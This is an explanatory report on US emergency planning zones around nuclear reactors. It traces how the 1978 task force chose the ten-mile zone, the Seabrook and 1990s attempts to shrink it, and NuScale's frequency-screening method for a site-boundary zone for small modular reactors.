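# Smaller emergency planning zones for small modular reactors: the argument from low accident frequency

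## What an emergency planning zone is and where the ten miles came from

An emergency planning zone (EPZ) is the area around a nuclear reactor where the plant's operator and the surrounding governments plan and rehearse how they would protect the public in an accident. Around a large US plant, the zone extends about ten miles. A second zone, about fifty miles in radius, covers contaminated food and water; "the zone" on its own means the first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, wrote both distances into its rules in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Both still apply to the large plants operating today.

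Developers of small modular reactors, which are much smaller than those plants and often stand several to a site, want the zone to end at the edge of the plant's own land. They argue that this is enough because their reactors are so unlikely to have a severe accident and would release so little if they had one. Since the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) took effect, they have been able to scale the zone to the dose they project. The strength of their argument depends partly on the purpose of the ten-mile distance, and the people who chose it explained their reasoning in detail.

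### What a severe accident can release

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because its fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, continue to decay. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, releasing some of its fission products. These endanger people outside if they escape the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Gases such as xenon and krypton escape most easily, followed by volatile solids such as iodine. Solids that do not vaporize escape far less easily.

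In 1978 a joint task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans*, known as NUREG-0396. The report describes how radioactive material released in a reactor accident exposes people. The passing plume and the material it drops on the ground irradiate the whole body from outside. Inhaled iodine collects in the thyroid, and other inhaled particles irradiate the lungs. If molten fuel melts through the containment floor, thousands of curies (a unit of radioactivity) escape because the soil holds back most of the material, but hundreds of millions can escape if the containment bursts.

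Radiation dose to a person is measured in rem; 1 rem is 10 millisieverts. Early illness starts at about 50 rem to the whole body and serious early injury at about 200. Authorities act at much lower doses, to limit cancers that would appear years later. The EPA's protective action guides are the projected doses at which officials should consider sheltering or evacuation. In 1978 they were 1 to 5 rem for the whole body and 5 to 25 rem for the thyroid. The task force insisted that the guides do not represent acceptable doses, and that no plan can guarantee that everyone stays below them.

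Sheltering means staying indoors while the plume passes, then leaving contaminated ground. A house with a basement cuts the dose from the cloud by half, and an ordinary house without one cuts it by about a quarter. People who evacuate in time can avoid the dose altogether. A major release may begin anywhere from half an hour to a day after the accident starts, and the plume then takes one to four hours to travel ten miles. In slow, stable air, a person two miles downwind who is warned promptly could walk crosswind out of the plume's path in about six minutes.

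NRC and EPA drew on calculations by D. C. Aldrich, who compared seven responses to a burst containment: no immediate action, three versions of sheltering, and evacuation after a delay of one, three or five hours. Evacuation within an hour cut early deaths and injuries to roughly zero at every distance. Within five miles, evacuation worked better than sheltering as long as the delay was short and few people stayed behind. Between five and ten miles, the difference was smaller, and sheltering in a basement might work as well as a fairly quick evacuation. Speed mattered a great deal for both measures throughout the ten miles, which is the practical reason for deciding on a response in advance.

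### What the zone obliges people to do

The NRC may not issue a first operating license for a large plant without finding "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. *Emergency plans* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists sixteen standards that the plans must meet. Five duties account for much of the work in a ten-mile zone:

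- The utility must notify state and local authorities, and there must be a way to alert everyone in the zone. The NRC's *Emergency Planning* (1980) set a design objective of 15 minutes for the first public alert, counted from the utility's call. Going street by street took several hours, so plants put up sirens.
- The utility must estimate how long the zone would take to empty. As the NRC (2021) explains, officials use the estimate mainly to choose a protective strategy, and sometimes to plan traffic control. A revision adopted by the NRC (2011) requires a new estimate when population growth lengthens the longest evacuation time by 30 minutes or 25 percent, whichever is less.
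- Utilities and governments must hold exercises and correct the failings these reveal. The 1980 rule made them annual at each plant. The NRC (1996) moved the site exercise to every second year, after a petition from the Virginia Electric Power Company.
- Residents must receive regular information on how they will hear of an accident and what to do first. Planners must also consider potassium iodide, which keeps radioactive iodine out of the thyroid, and arrange medical care for contaminated casualties.
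- State and local governments submit their plans to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA judges whether the plans are adequate and whether those governments can carry them out. In a licensing case its finding stands unless someone rebuts it.

Most of the offsite duties depend on where the zone ends. Under the present rule, the offsite planning standards and the FEMA review do not apply if the zone stays within the site boundary. A developer who gets approval for such a zone therefore avoids that part of the licensing process and does not have to rely on counties and states to cooperate with it.

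The NRC and EPA originally wanted officials to know what they would do in an emergency and to be able to reach one another. They did not want special fallout shelters, stockpiles of protective equipment for the public, or public participation in exercises.

The fifty-mile zone is for contaminated food, which exposes people more slowly than the plume does. Iodine settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. For the same concentration of iodine-131 in the air, drinking the milk can give the thyroid about 300 times the dose that breathing does. States plan how to trace and stop contaminated food, and farmers may have to move cows onto stored feed. Under the limits then in force, about 25 miles would have been enough. The task force doubled that distance because it expected health officials to recommend action on milk at much lower doses. It also reasoned that serious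 contamination would usually stay within fifty miles because the wind shifts and material settles out along the way.

### How the task force arrived at ten miles

In 1976 state radiation control officials asked the NRC to name the most severe accident they should plan for. The task force declined to name one, arguing that every accident differs in size and timing. The possible answers ranged from no planning, because a serious release is unlikely, to planning for the worst accident physically possible. The task force considered four ways of choosing: comparison with other risks, a probability below which no plan is needed, cost-effectiveness, and the consequences of a spectrum of accidents. It chose the last, "tempered by probability considerations", and worked upward from the milder accidents.

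The mildest group was the design basis accidents, which a plant's safety systems must be able to withstand. The standard case is a large pipe break that drains the cooling water. Licensing rules made this case deliberately harsh by assuming that all the noble gases and half the iodine enter the containment, which then leaks in weather that disperses the plume poorly. Across the 129 reactor units for which the task force collected results, the median whole-body dose at ten miles was about 0.1 rem, a tenth of the lowest guide. The median thyroid dose was about 4 rem, and it exceeded the lower guide of 5 rem at 30 percent of the units. Doses beyond ten miles did not exceed the upper guides at any site.

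The task force then considered accidents in which the core melts, using the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 federal analysis that was the first to calculate the probability and consequences of such accidents in detail. Doses generally exceeded the protective action guides only within about ten miles if the core melted through the containment floor, but could exceed them at very great distances if the containment burst. For a burst containment, the task force used early death and injury as its criterion instead of the guides. It found that doses of 200 rem were mostly confined to areas much closer to the plant.

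The task force then plotted all the study's core melt accidents together, as curves giving the chance of exceeding a certain dose at each distance once the core has melted. For doses at the level of the guides, the curves gave these values:

| Distance from the plant | Chance of exceeding the guides, given a core melt |
|---|---|
| 2 miles | 70% |
| 5 miles | 40% |
| 10 miles | 30% |

The chance falls only gradually from five miles to ten, and 30 percent is not negligible, so these figures alone could have justified a larger zone. The task force relied instead on the curves for much higher doses, which drop steeply at about ten miles. Aldrich's results supported the same distance, because beyond ten miles neither the choice between evacuation and sheltering nor the speed of either had much effect on early deaths and injuries. People farther out might still need protection, but officials could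 decide on it during the accident. The curves are also conservative, since they assume that the wind never shifts and that nobody takes shelter or leaves.

Two years later, NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (1980) summarized the reasoning. Outside the zone, doses from design basis accidents and most core melts would not exceed the guides, and even the worst core melts would generally not cause immediately life-threatening doses. The last reason was unrelated to dose. Detailed planning within ten miles would give officials "a substantial base for expansion of response efforts" if an accident proved worse than expected.

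Accident frequency played a limited part in the choice of ten miles. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The curves gave a 30 percent chance that a core melt would cause doses above the guides at ten miles, so the chance of such doses was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Over the 500 reactor-years that US plants would soon have accumulated, the task force put the chance at about one in a hundred. It warned repeatedly that the uncertainty was large.

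The task force also compared reactors with other hazards. Severe reactor accidents were at least a hundred times less likely than the hurricanes and tornadoes for which states prepare, and the government required no emergency plans for people living on flood plains. The task force still thought planning for reactor accidents appropriate, describing it as "a matter of prudence rather than necessity", though a strict probability test might well have ruled it out.

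The curves in NUREG-0396 assume that the core has already melted. If the core melt frequency were a hundred times lower and nothing else changed, the percentages at two, five and ten miles would stay the same. Probability did affect the mix of mild and severe releases behind the curves, and the decision not to make detailed plans for the most extreme cases. Both sides of the later dispute can therefore find support in NUREG-0396, but it offers little support for shrinking the zone on the basis of core melt frequency alone.

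### Three Mile Island and the 1980 rule

When the task force published its report in December 1978, the zones were only a recommendation. The NRC required utilities to plan for a "low population zone" close to the plant, which had a radius of two miles at Three Mile Island. Outside critics already thought state preparations were weak. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had called for more federal help in *Stronger Federal Assistance to States Needed for Radiation Emergency Response Planning* (1976).

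On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island lost cooling and part of its core melted. Little radioactivity escaped, but the response was confused. Some of the written plans classified accidents differently from others, and officials had to improvise evacuation plans for distances nobody had prepared for. The NRC acknowledged that the accident had confirmed some of the earlier criticism. It decided to rewrite its rules rather than do nothing or shut down the country's reactors at once. It gave first notice in July 1979 and proposed new rules in September and December, but before it finished, Congress put emergency planning provisions into the agency's authorization act for fiscal 1980. In December 1979, President Carter gave FEMA the lead in offsite planning.

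The NRC published the final rule on August 19, 1980, and it took effect that November. Until then, the NRC had relied mainly on remote sites and sound engineering. It now wrote that the Three Mile Island accident had made it clear that these "must be bolstered by the ability to take protective measures" during an accident. If an operating plant had serious gaps in its offsite plans, it had four months to fix them before the NRC would consider shutting it down.

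Industry commenters objected that the 15-minute alert had no scientific basis. Others complained that the rule gave states and counties a veto over nuclear plants. The NRC conceded that the technical basis for the alert was in dispute, that the cost might be significant, and that there might never be an accident that needed so fast an alert. It kept the requirement anyway, reasoning that emergency planning exists to protect people even in an event nobody expects.

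From the start, the rule allowed case-by-case zones for gas-cooled reactors and for any reactor below 250 megawatts thermal. Thermal megawatts measure heat output, which in a water-cooled plant is roughly three times the electrical output. NRC and FEMA suggested zones of about five miles for the plume and thirty for food. They justified the smaller zones on the grounds that these reactors contain less radioactive material and that many accidents would take longer to release it, and did not claim that small reactors would melt down less often.

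### Expected harm and defense in depth

The later cases argue over four quantities, which multiply together:

*expected harm per reactor-year = core damage frequency × chance of a large release given core damage × harm per release × share of that harm the response fails to avert*

Prevention lowers the first factor by making a severe accident less likely. Mitigation, which limits the harm once an accident has begun, lowers the rest. A strong containment lowers the second factor, and a small core lowers the third. Emergency planning lowers the fourth, because a prepared response should avert more harm than an improvised one.

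Suppose, for illustration, that core damage leads to a large release one time in ten, and that such a release would cause 1,000 casualties if nobody responded. Suppose also that 60 percent of those casualties would still occur with an improvised response, and 20 percent with a planned one. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 reactor-years, the expected casualties with an improvised response are 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 0.006 per reactor-year.

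| Expected casualties per reactor-year | Core damage once in 10,000 reactor-years | Core damage once in 1,000,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised response | 0.006 | 0.00006 |
| Planned response | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Benefit of planning | 0.004 | 0.00004 |

A hundredfold drop in accident frequency cuts the expected benefit of planning a hundredfold. Sirens, exercises and evacuation studies cost about the same at either frequency, so below some frequency they are not worth the money. This is the core of the developers' argument, and they add that their reactors also reduce the second and third factors. The product leaves out the harm from evacuation itself, which can injure and kill people. In its July 2026 rule proposal, the NRC cites that danger as a reason to reserve prompt, predetermined evacuation for the most severe accidents.

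The arithmetic is correct, but if the large release happens, the plan spares 400 people in either column. Planning hardly seems worthwhile in the second column only because the estimated probability of the release is so low.

Defense in depth is the long-standing principle that a reactor should have several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single layer working or on being right about it. Under this principle, a favorable analysis of the safety systems is not a reason to discount the emergency plan, because the plan exists partly in case that analysis is wrong, for instance because the analysts missed a way for an accident to start.

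NRC and EPA declined to base the planning zone on the low population zone because the size of that older zone depended mainly on how well a plant's safety systems would perform in a design basis accident. In the accidents that matter most for planning, some or all of those systems have failed, so a distance calculated on the assumption that they work has no meaning. In 1980 the NRC similarly said that the regulatory basis for the zones was a decision to plan conservatively, in addition to the caution already built into defense in depth.

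The principle supports having an offsite plan, but its weakness is that it does not determine whether the plan should reach two miles, ten or thirty. The task force did not require plans sized for the most severe and improbable accidents, only that plans for smaller ones be able to expand. If a zone ends at the site boundary, there is no dedicated offsite plan to expand, so responders would have to rely on the surrounding counties' general disaster plans.

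## Two early attempts: Seabrook in 1986 and the advanced designs of the 1990s

In spring 1985, less than five years after the NRC adopted the ten-mile zone, Baltimore Gas & Electric requested a two-mile zone for Calvert Cliffs, its plant on Chesapeake Bay. Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the nuclear industry, reported that many observers saw the request as a test case and that the industry hoped smaller zones would make plants seem safer and soften opposition to new ones. The NRC put off its answer until it knew more about source terms, which are the amount, kind and timing of radioactive releases in accidents. According to *Results of Evaluation of Emergency Planning for Evolutionary and Advanced Reactors* (Thompson, 1997), NRC staff told the utility in April 1988 that they could not consider the request because they were still studying severe accidents.

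### Why Seabrook needed a smaller zone

Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which owned Seabrook Station in the 1980s, had a more pressing reason to ask because it needed workable offsite plans in two states. The plant stands on the New Hampshire coast near the Massachusetts border. *Seabrook Station*, a NextEra Energy Resources web page for residents, lists 17 New Hampshire communities and six in Massachusetts within the plant's ten-mile zone.

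Massachusetts did not supply an emergency plan for its part of the zone because it concluded that no adequate plan was possible there. In January 1987 the commissioners who head the NRC barred their staff from issuing even a low-power license. The NRC (1987) told Senator Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire that the commissioners first wanted to decide whether such a license could be issued without a Massachusetts plan.

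A one-mile zone would lie entirely in New Hampshire, so the company would no longer need a Massachusetts plan.

### What the risk study calculated

The case for one mile rested on a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of possible accident sequences, their frequencies and their consequences. The consulting firm Pickard, Lowe and Garrick completed one for Seabrook in 1983 and, in April 1986, produced a shorter study that applied the results to emergency planning. Thomas Novak, an NRC official, described the shorter study in a memorandum to Harold Denton, the head of reactor regulation. The agency filed the memorandum with Denton's *Deficient Operator Actions Following Dual Function Valve Failures* (1986), an unrelated note.

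The consultants concluded that evacuating one mile around Seabrook would protect the public at least as well as evacuating ten miles around the plants in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They made three comparisons:

- They calculated the risk of early death for people within a mile who take no immediate protective action, and compared it with a safety goal that the NRC had proposed.
- They compared early deaths at Seabrook after a one-mile evacuation with the Reactor Safety Study's figures, which assumed an evacuation out to 25 miles.
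- They calculated the risk of doses of 1, 5, 50 and 200 rem at various distances from Seabrook, again without immediate protective action, and compared it with the 1978 task force's results for ten miles.

The consultants took their source terms from the Reactor Safety Study, with some changes, and left newer and more favorable research to a companion report. Their core melt frequency was somewhat higher than the study's because they had accounted more fully for component failures and for failures that depend on one another. They therefore relied neither on smaller releases nor on core melts being rare.

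The improvement came from what happens after the core melts. Emergency planners worry most about accidents in which the containment breaks open early or the release bypasses it. The share of core melts that led to such accidents was more than 300 times smaller at Seabrook, mainly because the consultants gave credit for the strength of the containment. Seabrook's case therefore relied on a low frequency of large early releases. This fitted the 1978 reasoning better than an argument from rare core melts would have, because a stronger containment does lower the task force's dose curves.

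Relying on the containment also made the case very sensitive to errors in analyzing it. Suppose, for illustration, that one core melt in ten causes a large early release at an ordinary plant. At Seabrook the figure would be one in 3,000. If a core melts once in 20,000 reactor-years, such a release would occur once in 60 million reactor-years. But if the analysts had missed a path out of the containment that opens in one core melt in a hundred, it would occur about once in 2 million reactor-years, some thirty times as often.

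Much of Novak's checklist covered such paths. Hydrogen might detonate inside the containment, or the concrete might fail in one spot before it failed as a whole. Air-operated valves might malfunction under high pressure. A pipe carrying reactor water might break outside the building.

### What the outside review found

The NRC gave the technical review to Brookhaven National Laboratory, a federal laboratory in New York, which proposed to finish in three months. Brookhaven planned to recheck the accident probabilities and build its own structural model of the containment. In *A Review of the Seabrook Station Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, Khatib-Rahbar, Agrawal and colleagues (1985) had already examined for Brookhaven how the containment might fail and what would escape, and had found releases comparable in size to those in the Reactor Safety Study. But the NRC's review of the 1983 assessment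 had stopped in January 1985, when the utility restricted its funding, and no one had completely reviewed the part of the model that produces the core melt frequency.

Brookhaven delivered a draft on December 5, 1986, and wrote in the preface that it could not validate any of the risk profiles or accident sequence probabilities. It had examined selected questions about large early releases and had also looked at accidents that begin while the reactor is shut down, which the company's studies had not covered in depth. A strong containment does not help in such an accident if workers have opened it for maintenance.

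NRC staff thought the draft was hasty and too negative. Benaraya (1987), in *Comments Pertinent to BNL Report "Technical Evaluation of the EPZ Sensitivity Study"*, complained that Brookhaven dwelt on what it had not done. According to Benaraya, the draft's summary did not discuss how the containment would respond, even though the company's claims depended on that. It also presented pessimistic bounds in a way that would lead readers to mistake them for likely values. Benaraya wanted expert judgment on plain questions, such as whether a core melt was likely to rupture the containment and whether a fivefold change in core melt frequency would alter any conclusion about Seabrook.

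Some of these comments weakened the company's case. Its consultants had apparently used failure data from pairs of valves in series to represent single valves. Benaraya called this highly optimistic, since two valves in series leak far less often than one.

The staff and Brookhaven also disagreed about the steam generators, whose thin tubes separate the reactor water from steam that leaves the containment. If the tubes burst during a core melt, radioactive material can escape however strong the containment is. Brookhaven put the chance of this at 1 to 30 percent. Benaraya thought the most likely value was close to zero, and objected that the range expressed how likely the experts were to be mistaken, not a physical probability. On that reading, the tubes would never burst if the experts were right that they would hold, but might burst every time the core melted at high pressure if the experts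 were wrong. The low figure is then no more comforting, because a single mistaken judgment could eliminate much of the 300-fold improvement.

### The petition and the licensing board

The NRC told Congress in 1986 that the company had at first asked only for a technical review. On December 18, less than two weeks after Brookhaven's draft, the company petitioned for the one-mile zone. Zech (1986), the NRC's chairman, explained that it had applied for both an exemption and a waiver, the two kinds of relief that the rules allow. An exemption requires special circumstances and no undue risk to the public, while a waiver requires evidence that applying the rule to this plant would not serve the purpose for which the NRC adopted it.

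Both routes required Seabrook to be a special case, and some of the staff had doubted that it was. The memorandum to Denton enclosed a decision chart by Themis Speis, another NRC official. Speis asked whether Seabrook differed significantly from other pressurized-water reactors with large dry containments and, if not, whether there was an immediate need to exempt it. If both answers were no, the chart ended with the words "give up!" A containment that justified a one-mile zone at Seabrook might justify a similar zone at other plants, in which case the proper course was to change the rule for all of them.

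Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study, and Joseph Hendrie, a former NRC chairman, submitted affidavits supporting the petition. So did David Aldrich, whose comparison of sheltering and evacuation had helped the 1978 task force choose a ten-mile zone.

Robinson (1986), a director at Yankee Atomic Electric Company, argued from the practice of emergency planning in *Affidavit of John G. Robinson*. He thought a zone of less than a mile was technically justifiable but a mile was prudent. He argued that a small zone would concentrate planning on the people most at risk, who would otherwise compete for resources with people who would benefit little. If an accident proved worse than expected, responders could extend protective actions outward "on an ad hoc basis", as the 1978 task force had intended for places beyond ten miles.

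However, the two expansions differ greatly in scale. A ten-mile circle has a hundred times the area of a one-mile circle, so responders expanding from one mile to ten would improvise in 99 percent of the area, including the part in Massachusetts. The task force had expected responders to improvise only where early deaths and injuries were unlikely.

New Hampshire's members of Congress opposed any reduction in the ten-mile zone and urged the NRC in a letter to "exhibit leadership beyond the site boundary" (U.S. House of Representatives, 1986). A second letter, which the NRC indexed in September 1986, called the request a retreat to the position before Three Mile Island, when the plant's engineered safety features alone counted as adequate.

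An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three judges that hears disputes over reactor licenses, had to decide only whether the company had made a prima facie case. If it had, the commissioners would rule on the waiver themselves. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1987) of February 12, the judges said they wanted evidence that would cause "reasonable minds to inquire further", an intermediate standard of proof. They did not expect final staff studies before late 1987, so they asked for preliminary conclusions.

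On April 22 the judges ruled that the company had not made its case. Thompson quotes their finding that in several areas it had not presented "full and complete results sufficient to inspire confidence" that the motion deserved further consideration. The judges deliberately left room to grant the petition on better evidence, as the NRC (1987) noted in a letter that June. The staff had still not finished its own review.

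Seabrook eventually opened without Massachusetts's cooperation, and its zone stayed at ten miles. In November 1987 the NRC changed its rules for judging offsite planning where state or local governments decline to take part. The company prepared its own plan for the Massachusetts communities, and the commissioners lifted their ban on a low-power license in a later *Memorandum and Order*. The plant held a full exercise in June 1988, and opponents challenged both the exercise and the plan, as an NRC appeal decision records. Cordes (1991), in *Litigation Report 1991-02*, reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the full-power authorization that January.

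### The advanced designs of the 1990s

The question soon came up again as developers proposed reactors with passive safety features, which rely on natural forces such as gravity and convection instead of powered pumps. In April 1993 the NRC staff sent the commissioners a paper, SECY-93-092, on four designs: PRISM, cooled by liquid sodium; the MHTGR, cooled by helium; PIUS, a Swedish pressurized-water reactor; and CANDU 3, a Canadian heavy-water reactor. Among other issues, the staff asked whether advanced reactors with passive features should have smaller zones and lighter planning requirements.

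The staff proposed no change for the time being, as Thompson recounts. But it promised direction by the time a developer sought certification, the NRC's approval of a standard design, so that the developer could still take emergency planning into account. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, had reviewed a draft that winter in *Issues Pertaining to the Advanced Reactor (PRISM, MHTGR, and PIUS)* (1993). The committee recommended linking the work on emergency planning closely to the work on accidents and source terms, to avoid unnecessary conservatism.

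The commissioners agreed with the committee on that point. Chilk (1993), in *Issues Pertaining to the Advanced Reactor (PRISM, MHTGR, and PIUS)*, reported their unanimous view that it was "premature to reach a conclusion on emergency planning for advanced reactors". They said existing requirements would apply to the reviews under way, but the staff should "remain open to suggestions" for simpler planning at reactors with greater safety margins and should propose technical criteria for it. The commissioners also asked for work on a severe accident at the MHTGR, in which air enters through a broken coolant boundary, the graphite burns, and the fuel particles lose the coatings that hold in their radioactive material. Any smaller zone for that reactor would depend on the consequences of such an accident.

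Industry groups proposed their own criteria. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) repeatedly told the NRC that it wanted planning requirements updated for the new designs, including when it submitted *Technical Aspects of Advanced Light Water Reactor Emergency Planning* (1993). EPRI's criteria required the containment to withstand a core damage accident and the dose half a mile away to stay within 1 rem for about 24 hours. They also required the frequency of core damage to be less than one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and the combined frequency of all sequences exceeding 1 rem to be less than one in a million.

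The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set out a different scheme at a meeting that NRC staff summarized in *Public Meeting on January 24, 1995, Regarding the Reassessment of Emergency Planning* (1995). A "response area" near the plant would keep most of the existing duties, including prompt notification. It would extend to where the dose stays below 1 rem for about a day after a "maximum credible accident". Outside it, in an "awareness area", the effects of an accident would be small and slow.

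Each proposal separates accidents that require planning from those too rare to plan for. EPRI used a numerical threshold to make this distinction, while the Nuclear Energy Institute used the word "credible". The staff objected that EPRI had not explained how its criteria would determine the size of a zone. The criteria seemed to describe a plant safe enough to need little or no offsite planning.

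### Why the staff kept the 1978 reasoning

By 1995 nobody was pursuing certification of PRISM, the MHTGR or PIUS, and the staff lacked adequate data on them. It turned to four water-cooled designs that were further along. Two of them, the System 80+ and the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, were improved versions of existing plants. The AP600 and the Simplified Boiling Water Reactor relied on passive features. The staff applied the 1978 task force's tests to these designs and hired Brookhaven to calculate the core melt cases. Thompson reported the results to the commissioners in January 1997, in the paper known as SECY-97-020:

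| What the 1978 task force considered | Result for the new designs | Case for a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis accidents | Doses fall below the guides within about 2 miles | Yes, if this were the only test |
| Milder core melts | Chance of exceeding 1 rem drops substantially at about 10 miles | No |
| Severe core melts | Chance of exceeding 200 rem drops substantially at about 10 miles | No |
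| Time from recognizing the accident to the release | As little as 1½ hours, against half an hour in 1978 | No, the public still needs a prompt alert |
| Mix of radioactive materials | Essentially the same | No |

The new designs had lower calculated accident probabilities, but the emergency planning distance hardly changed because the consequences of a core melt were much the same as at existing plants.

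The staff could have recommended a different method. Thompson noted that the 1978 task force had decided against using risk, probability or cost-effectiveness, partly because it was hard to set a threshold for any of them. Considering consequences did help planners identify useful preparations and limit the scope of their work. Severe accidents at the new plants were very unlikely but still possible. The Commission's 1986 safety goal policy also treated emergency response as additional defense in depth, and a zone based on consequences fits that policy.

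The staff did describe how a zone might shrink. Planners could leave some accident sequences out, either because they were so improbable or because design features prevented them or limited their consequences. Before recommending this, the staff wanted to resolve three issues:

- the probability, "if any", below which emergency planning may ignore an accident
- whether more safety in one layer of defense in depth can justify less in another
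- whether federal, state and local emergency agencies would accept the change

It resolved none of them. The work would have taken considerable staff time, and no company had petitioned for a change, though the Nuclear Energy Institute had said in November 1996 that it might. The NRC did not begin a general rulemaking on smaller zones for new reactors until 2015.

Thompson also allowed for an argument that did not depend on a probability floor. The staff would use the same process for designs such as the MHTGR, and a change might be warranted where the releases were smaller, slower or different in composition. A developer whose reactor could release little material would therefore have a stronger claim under the 1978 reasoning than one whose reactor was less likely to melt.

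### Evidence, principle and consent

The licensing board refused Seabrook's request because the evidence was inadequate. It left the company free to try again, and in principle the company could overcome the refusal by finishing the studies, correcting the valve data and analyzing the accidents it had skipped. The NRC staff gave Calvert Cliffs a similar answer, except that the missing research was the NRC's own.

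In 1997 the staff accepted that severe accidents at the new plants would be less likely and in most cases slower to cause a release. Its reservations about a probability floor and about trading one layer of protection for another were mainly matters of principle. The commissioners would have to settle these as policy, so developers could not remove them with a better risk study. The letter about a retreat to the position before Three Mile Island had raised the same objection against Seabrook, but the board could refuse that petition without addressing the objection.

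Evidence and principle are harder to separate once someone proposes a specific frequency cutoff, because a limit of one in a million is useful only if analysts can tell whether an accident falls below it. NUREG-1150, an NRC study of the risks at five existing plants, had recently found large uncertainty in estimates of accident frequency.

The NRC had also denied three petitions for more planning, which sought, among other things, a wider zone or one sized to each site. It cited its earlier decision on the Shoreham plant in New York, where it wrote that the safety margins of the ten-mile radius had been "qualitatively found adequate as a matter of judgment". A more exact calculation does not easily displace a distance chosen by judgment, whether it supports a larger zone or a smaller one.

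At Seabrook, a smaller zone would have made Massachusetts's agreement unnecessary. In 1997, by contrast, the staff wanted to settle whether state and local agencies would accept a smaller zone before recommending one. Under that approach, a developer who wanted a site-boundary zone to avoid depending on the surrounding governments might first have to win their support.

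## NuScale's method for a zone that ends at the site boundary

In 1997 the NRC staff left open whether any accident is so improbable that emergency planners may ignore it. NuScale Power, an Oregon company that designs small modular reactors, later proposed a threshold of one in ten million per reactor per year. The threshold is part of NuScale's zone-sizing method, which the NRC approved in 2022. Analysts list the ways the core could be damaged, drop those less likely than the threshold, and calculate radiation doses for the rest. If the doses at the site boundary are low enough, the zone can end there.

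NuScale estimates that all the accidents that could damage one of its cores, apart from those started by earthquakes, have a combined frequency below one in ten million per year. The threshold could therefore exclude them all before anyone calculates a dose.

### The reactor and its calculated accident frequency

The plant described in NuScale's *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2015) has up to 12 reactor modules, each producing 160 megawatts of heat and 50 megawatts of electricity. Each reactor vessel sits inside its own containment vessel, and the modules stand partly submerged in a shared pool below ground level. Water circulates through the core by natural convection, without pumps, and in an emergency the pool absorbs the heat. After a design basis accident, the safety systems need neither electricity nor an operator for 72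 hours. NuScale calculates that if all 12 modules shut down and nothing cooled the pool, the water would take several months to boil down to the wall around the spent fuel.

The next version of NuScale's report, *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2018), gives a core damage frequency of 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ per module-year, or about one in 11 million. This figure comes from the risk assessment that NuScale sent the NRC in January 2017 and is the sum of the frequencies of 225 accident sequences. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate for the large plants of the 1970s was about 550 times higher.

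The total covers equipment failures, fires, floods, high winds, and accidents during shutdown and refueling, but not earthquakes. It applies to a single module, so the expected rate of core damage at a 12-module plant is about once in 900,000 years. Both figures are calculated, since nobody had built such a plant, and NRC reviewers found problems in the design late in their review.

### The industry's white paper of 2013

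NuScale started from a white paper that the Nuclear Energy Institute sent to the NRC in December 2013, which proposed a general framework for water-cooled designs. Two years earlier, the NRC staff had written that smaller zones might suit small modular reactors and that it expected the industry to work out how to calculate them.

It argued that small reactors contain less radioactive material and release it more slowly, and that several decades of research suggested the older accident analyses were too pessimistic. Smaller zones would also help commercially, because a small reactor might replace a coal plant next to its industrial customers, and a smaller zone would simplify dealings with them and with nearby towns.

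Under the framework, analysts would use the plant's own risk assessment to help size the zone. Designers would add further ways to limit an accident, to allow for errors in that assessment. The institute kept the dose tests of the 1978 task force and added two limits for the whole plant: core damage less than once in 100,000 years, and a large release less than once in a million years.

The NRC commented on the paper but did not endorse it. The hardest question was which accidents to include, and in 2015 the NRC staff listed it among the issues that might need a decision from the commissioners. NuScale's method provides an answer for only one family of designs.

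### How the method works

The NRC approved the version in NuScale's *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2022). A company applying to build a plant would follow these steps:

1. List every core damage sequence in the plant's risk assessment. A sequence is one path from a starting event, such as a pipe break, through the success or failure of each safety system. The frequencies may assume that operators follow their emergency procedures. They may not assume that operators limit the accident by other means later, because the odds of that are hard to estimate.
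2. Keep every sequence with an estimated frequency of at least 10⁻⁷ per module-year, and drop every sequence at or below 10⁻⁸. For those in between, look at the uncertainty in the estimate. Keep the sequence if its 95th percentile, which the true frequency should exceed only 5 percent of the time, reaches 10⁻⁷.
3. Screen earthquake sequences separately, because the uncertainty in their frequencies is much larger. NuScale treats the criteria for this step as proprietary and leaves them out of the public version.
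4. Check whether each remaining accident could damage several modules.
5. Sort the accidents by what happens to the containment. An accident is "less severe" if the containment stays intact and "more severe" if it fails or the release bypasses it. If the outcome is uncertain, analyze both.
6. Consider other sources of risk, such as the spent fuel pool, a reactor part dropped during refueling, or a nearby volcano.
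7. Calculate how much radioactive material escapes and what dose it causes at each distance. People in the model stay where they are, without sheltering or leaving. The weather comes from at least three years of data, and the worst year counts.
8. Set the zone at the largest distance that any of the dose tests requires, or at the site boundary if that is farther out.

The dose tests depend on the type of accident:

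| Accident | Time exposed | Test at the edge of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis release | 96 hours | Average dose below 1 rem, and below 5 rem in weather worse than 95 percent of cases |
| Core damage, containment intact | 96 hours | The same |
| Core damage, containment failed or bypassed | 24 hours | Based on a dose of 200 rem; NuScale withholds the exact test |

The 2018 version stated the last test in full. If the core was damaged, the chance of exceeding 200 rem at the edge of the zone had to be less than one in 1,000.

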